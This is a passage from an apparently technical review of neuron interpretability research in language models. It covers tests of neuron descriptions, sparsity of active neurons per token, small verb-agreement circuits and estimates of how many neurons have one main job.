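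A guess that uses no information about the text can still recover some of the damage if the neuron's average activation is far from zero. In the sparse Python model of Gao and colleagues, replacing one signal with a constant undid about 82 percent of the damage from setting it to zero. It would help to compare the 73 percent with the amount recovered by a constant, or by the description of another neuron. A constant should do worse for a neuron that is active on few tokens, so 73 percent would be impressive for such a neuron.

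### Writing text to order

In the last test, a model uses the description to write text that should activate the neuron. Tigges and colleagues report that this text made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

Detection and simulation use existing passages, so their results depend on the distribution of those passages. If Colorado and skiing always appeared together, the descriptions "Colorado" and "skiing" would do equally well in both tests. But text that activates the neuron more strongly than anything in the corpus has to be new, and a description that named only something that often appears with the real trigger would be much less likely to produce such text.

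The hand-built neuron with ten small extra weights has activation ReLU(A + B + 0.4k − 1), where k is the number of extra features present. The record from a million inputs, meaning the strongest activation among them, will usually be 2.2, from an input with A, B and three of the extra features. A writer who believes the neuron detects only "A and B" will include only those two and get an activation of 1. To break the record, the writer has to know about the extra features too. Including all ten along with A and B raises the activation to 5.

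Record-breaking text is evidence only about what raises the neuron's activation. A writer with a good description of the Colorado mode could break the record without learning that tornadoes also activate the neuron. A writer who could measure the activation after each attempt might also succeed mainly by trial and error. The strictest version of the test would give the description to a writer who can't see activations and compare the results with text written from a slightly wrong description.

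testingthewaters asked which prompts and documents the Goodfire results rest on, and proposed several kinds of text that would show how far they generalise. Among them are strings of random words, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, system prompts, jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) and puzzles whose rules the model has to learn from the prompt. These would test descriptions in places where neither the describer nor the writer had any reason to look. As a minimum standard, testingthewaters suggests that an explanation should help someone predict the model's behaviour better than simply reading the prompt would.

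### How many neurons a token needs

Tigges and colleagues also tested whether the weak activations that descriptions tend to miss are important to the model. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router chooses a few groups of neurons, called experts, for each token. The team kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2 percent to zero. The loss rose by 2.9 percent, which, if the original loss was 2 nats, would mean the model gave the correct token about 6 percent less probability on average.

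inneratom-ai replies that one further expert handles every token and that the Goodfire team left it untouched. When that expert's neurons are included, the model keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons. Ranking all the active neurons together is more efficient, with 12 percent being enough for the same loss.

The Gemma 3 figures from inneratom-ai come from a comparison of 23 open models, all limited to the same 2.9 percent. Six were mixture-of-experts models and 17 were dense, meaning that every neuron runs on every token. The pattern in Gemma 3 held in all four dense families. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them.

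| Family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed rises even though the share falls by almost half. Whether this counts against Goodfire depends on the claim. The falling share supports the view that models use their neurons selectively. But explaining a whole prediction means describing the neurons that contribute to it, and 286,000 descriptions for one token are far too many for a person to read.

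Using a mixture-of-experts model may also have made the neurons look cleaner. Expert neurons seem very selective on the tokens the router sends them. But when inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens by ordinary clustering instead of by the router in two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity in those models came from sorting the tokens into groups. This might not hold for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, whose router depends much less on which token it is handling, and inneratom-ai has not yet checked.

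### Two hundred neurons for a verb

A single behaviour can need far fewer neurons. Arora and colleagues looked for the neurons that make verbs agree with their subjects in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The parent" it should prefer "is". For each neuron, they calculated

score = (activation on the first prompt − activation on the second) × gradient

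where the gradient is how much a small rise in the activation changes the gap between the two verbs' logits. If a neuron's activation is 4 after "parents" and 1 after "parent", and each unit widens the gap by 0.2, its score is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6.

To get cleaner gradients, they treated parts of the network as fixed during the gradient calculation. For example, when Swish receives an input of 3, it outputs about 0.95 times that input, so they treated it as multiplication by 0.95. They also fixed the attention patterns and the scaling in normalisation. The route from a neuron to the logits then consists entirely of multiplications by weights and constants. The score therefore depends on both the weights and the constants, and the constants change with every prompt.

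When Arora and colleagues fixed everything except about 200 neurons at its average, the model kept almost its full preference for the right verb. When they fixed those 200 neurons at their averages instead, the preference nearly disappeared. The model has 458,752 neurons, so the circuit contains fewer than one in 2,000 of them. On a question that requires going from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, they found small sets of neurons for the separate steps, and changing those neurons' activations could change the answer.

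They also offer a reason why earlier comparisons favoured sparse autoencoders. Those studies often treated the entries of an MLP layer's output vector as its neurons. The output weights have already mixed the neurons together by that point, so these entries are no more special than the 768 entries of BERT's sentence vector. Circuits made from them were about 100 times as large as circuits made from the actual neurons. A better way of calculating scores closed most of the remaining gap.

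The 200 neurons control the choice between two forms of a verb in sentences built from templates, while the 286,000, which are in a different model, preserve the probabilities of everything that might come next in ordinary text. Finding the small circuit doesn't show whether each of its neurons has a short description, since a neuron can strongly affect a verb and also do many other things in other text.

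### One main job for nine poles in ten

Cammarata's estimate for Qwen3-32B, a dense model, is the broadest recent claim about neuron descriptions. In the audits, roughly 90 percent of neuron poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. Cammarata found similar results in much larger models, including Kimi K3, which has trillions of parameters.

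The percentage depends on how far into the weak activations one looks. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines of the period, and a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to people connected with him and to MAGA hats. Each of these could count as one subject or several, as could an idiom that exists in two languages.

There is also more than one way to set the activation cutoff. Suppose the Titanic neuron's strongest activation is 20, and the top 1 percent of its activations are those above 3. A cutoff at the top 1 percent would include activations of 4, where steam engines might appear, while a cutoff at half the maximum would exclude everything below 10. Cammarata prefers to treat each neuron according to its own range rather than apply one rule to all, and included an overall percentage mainly because early readers felt lost without one.

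Some of the extra jobs were errors by the tool used to find them. The Titanic neuron often fires just before "boat", but the tool missed this connection because it used only the preceding text. The next word was also the link between the texts for the neuron that adds "John" in the work of Shone and Dunlap.

Readers can't yet check the 90 percent figure, because it rests on judgments about what counts as one job. inneratom-ai plans to test it with a labelling study. Independent raters who don't know whether they are looking at a neuron or a random direction would make the study much more convincing, as they did for BERT.

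### Which evidence comes from weights

None of these descriptions is a weight reading in the strict sense, and the studies use weights to very different degrees.

| Evidence | What it uses |
|---|---|
| Explanations by Bills and colleagues and Choi and colleagues | Strongest activations |
| Coverage tests by Huang and colleagues | All activations above zero |
| Subcircuits and modes | Connections between neurons, traced on particular texts |
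| Detection, simulation and writing tests | Activations, or the effect of replacing them |
| Sparsity measurements | Activations ranked by size, and the loss after removing the weakest |
| Verb circuits in Llama | Activations multiplied by gradients, which depend on the weights and the prompt |

The tests would work just as well on a description drawn only from weights. Someone could read "promotes 'again'" from a neuron's output vector, rewrite it as a prediction about when the neuron fires, and give it to the same judge. Bills and colleagues tried explanations based on weights as early as 2023. A fair comparison would test both descriptions on the same passages, including near misses.

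### Weak activations

According to Tigges and colleagues, neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. They also find that the stronger an activation is, the more the model depends on it and the more precisely they can describe it. Describing strong activations would then be adequate for most purposes. Strong activations accounted for much less of a neuron's effect in the image classifier ResNet-50, but the two results may not conflict, because the ResNet-50 measure ignored signs and the inputs were photographs rather than tokens.

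"Weak" also has two meanings. The percentiles compare an activation with the same neuron's other activations, while the sparsity test compares it with other neurons' activations on the same token. A neuron whose activations are always small could be at its own maximum and still be among the 92.2 percent that the test removes. This matters for neurons like the "again" neuron in OLMo-7B, whose clearest examples had small activations.

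Tigges and colleagues also describe restoring a sparsified model's reasoning with "double-negative activations". These are presumably cases like the "again" examples, with both dot products below zero. If so, ranking by size discards some activations that the model's reasoning depends on, though they may have little effect on the average loss. The average can hide such damage because a 2.9 percent rise overall could come from a 29 percent rise on one token in ten.
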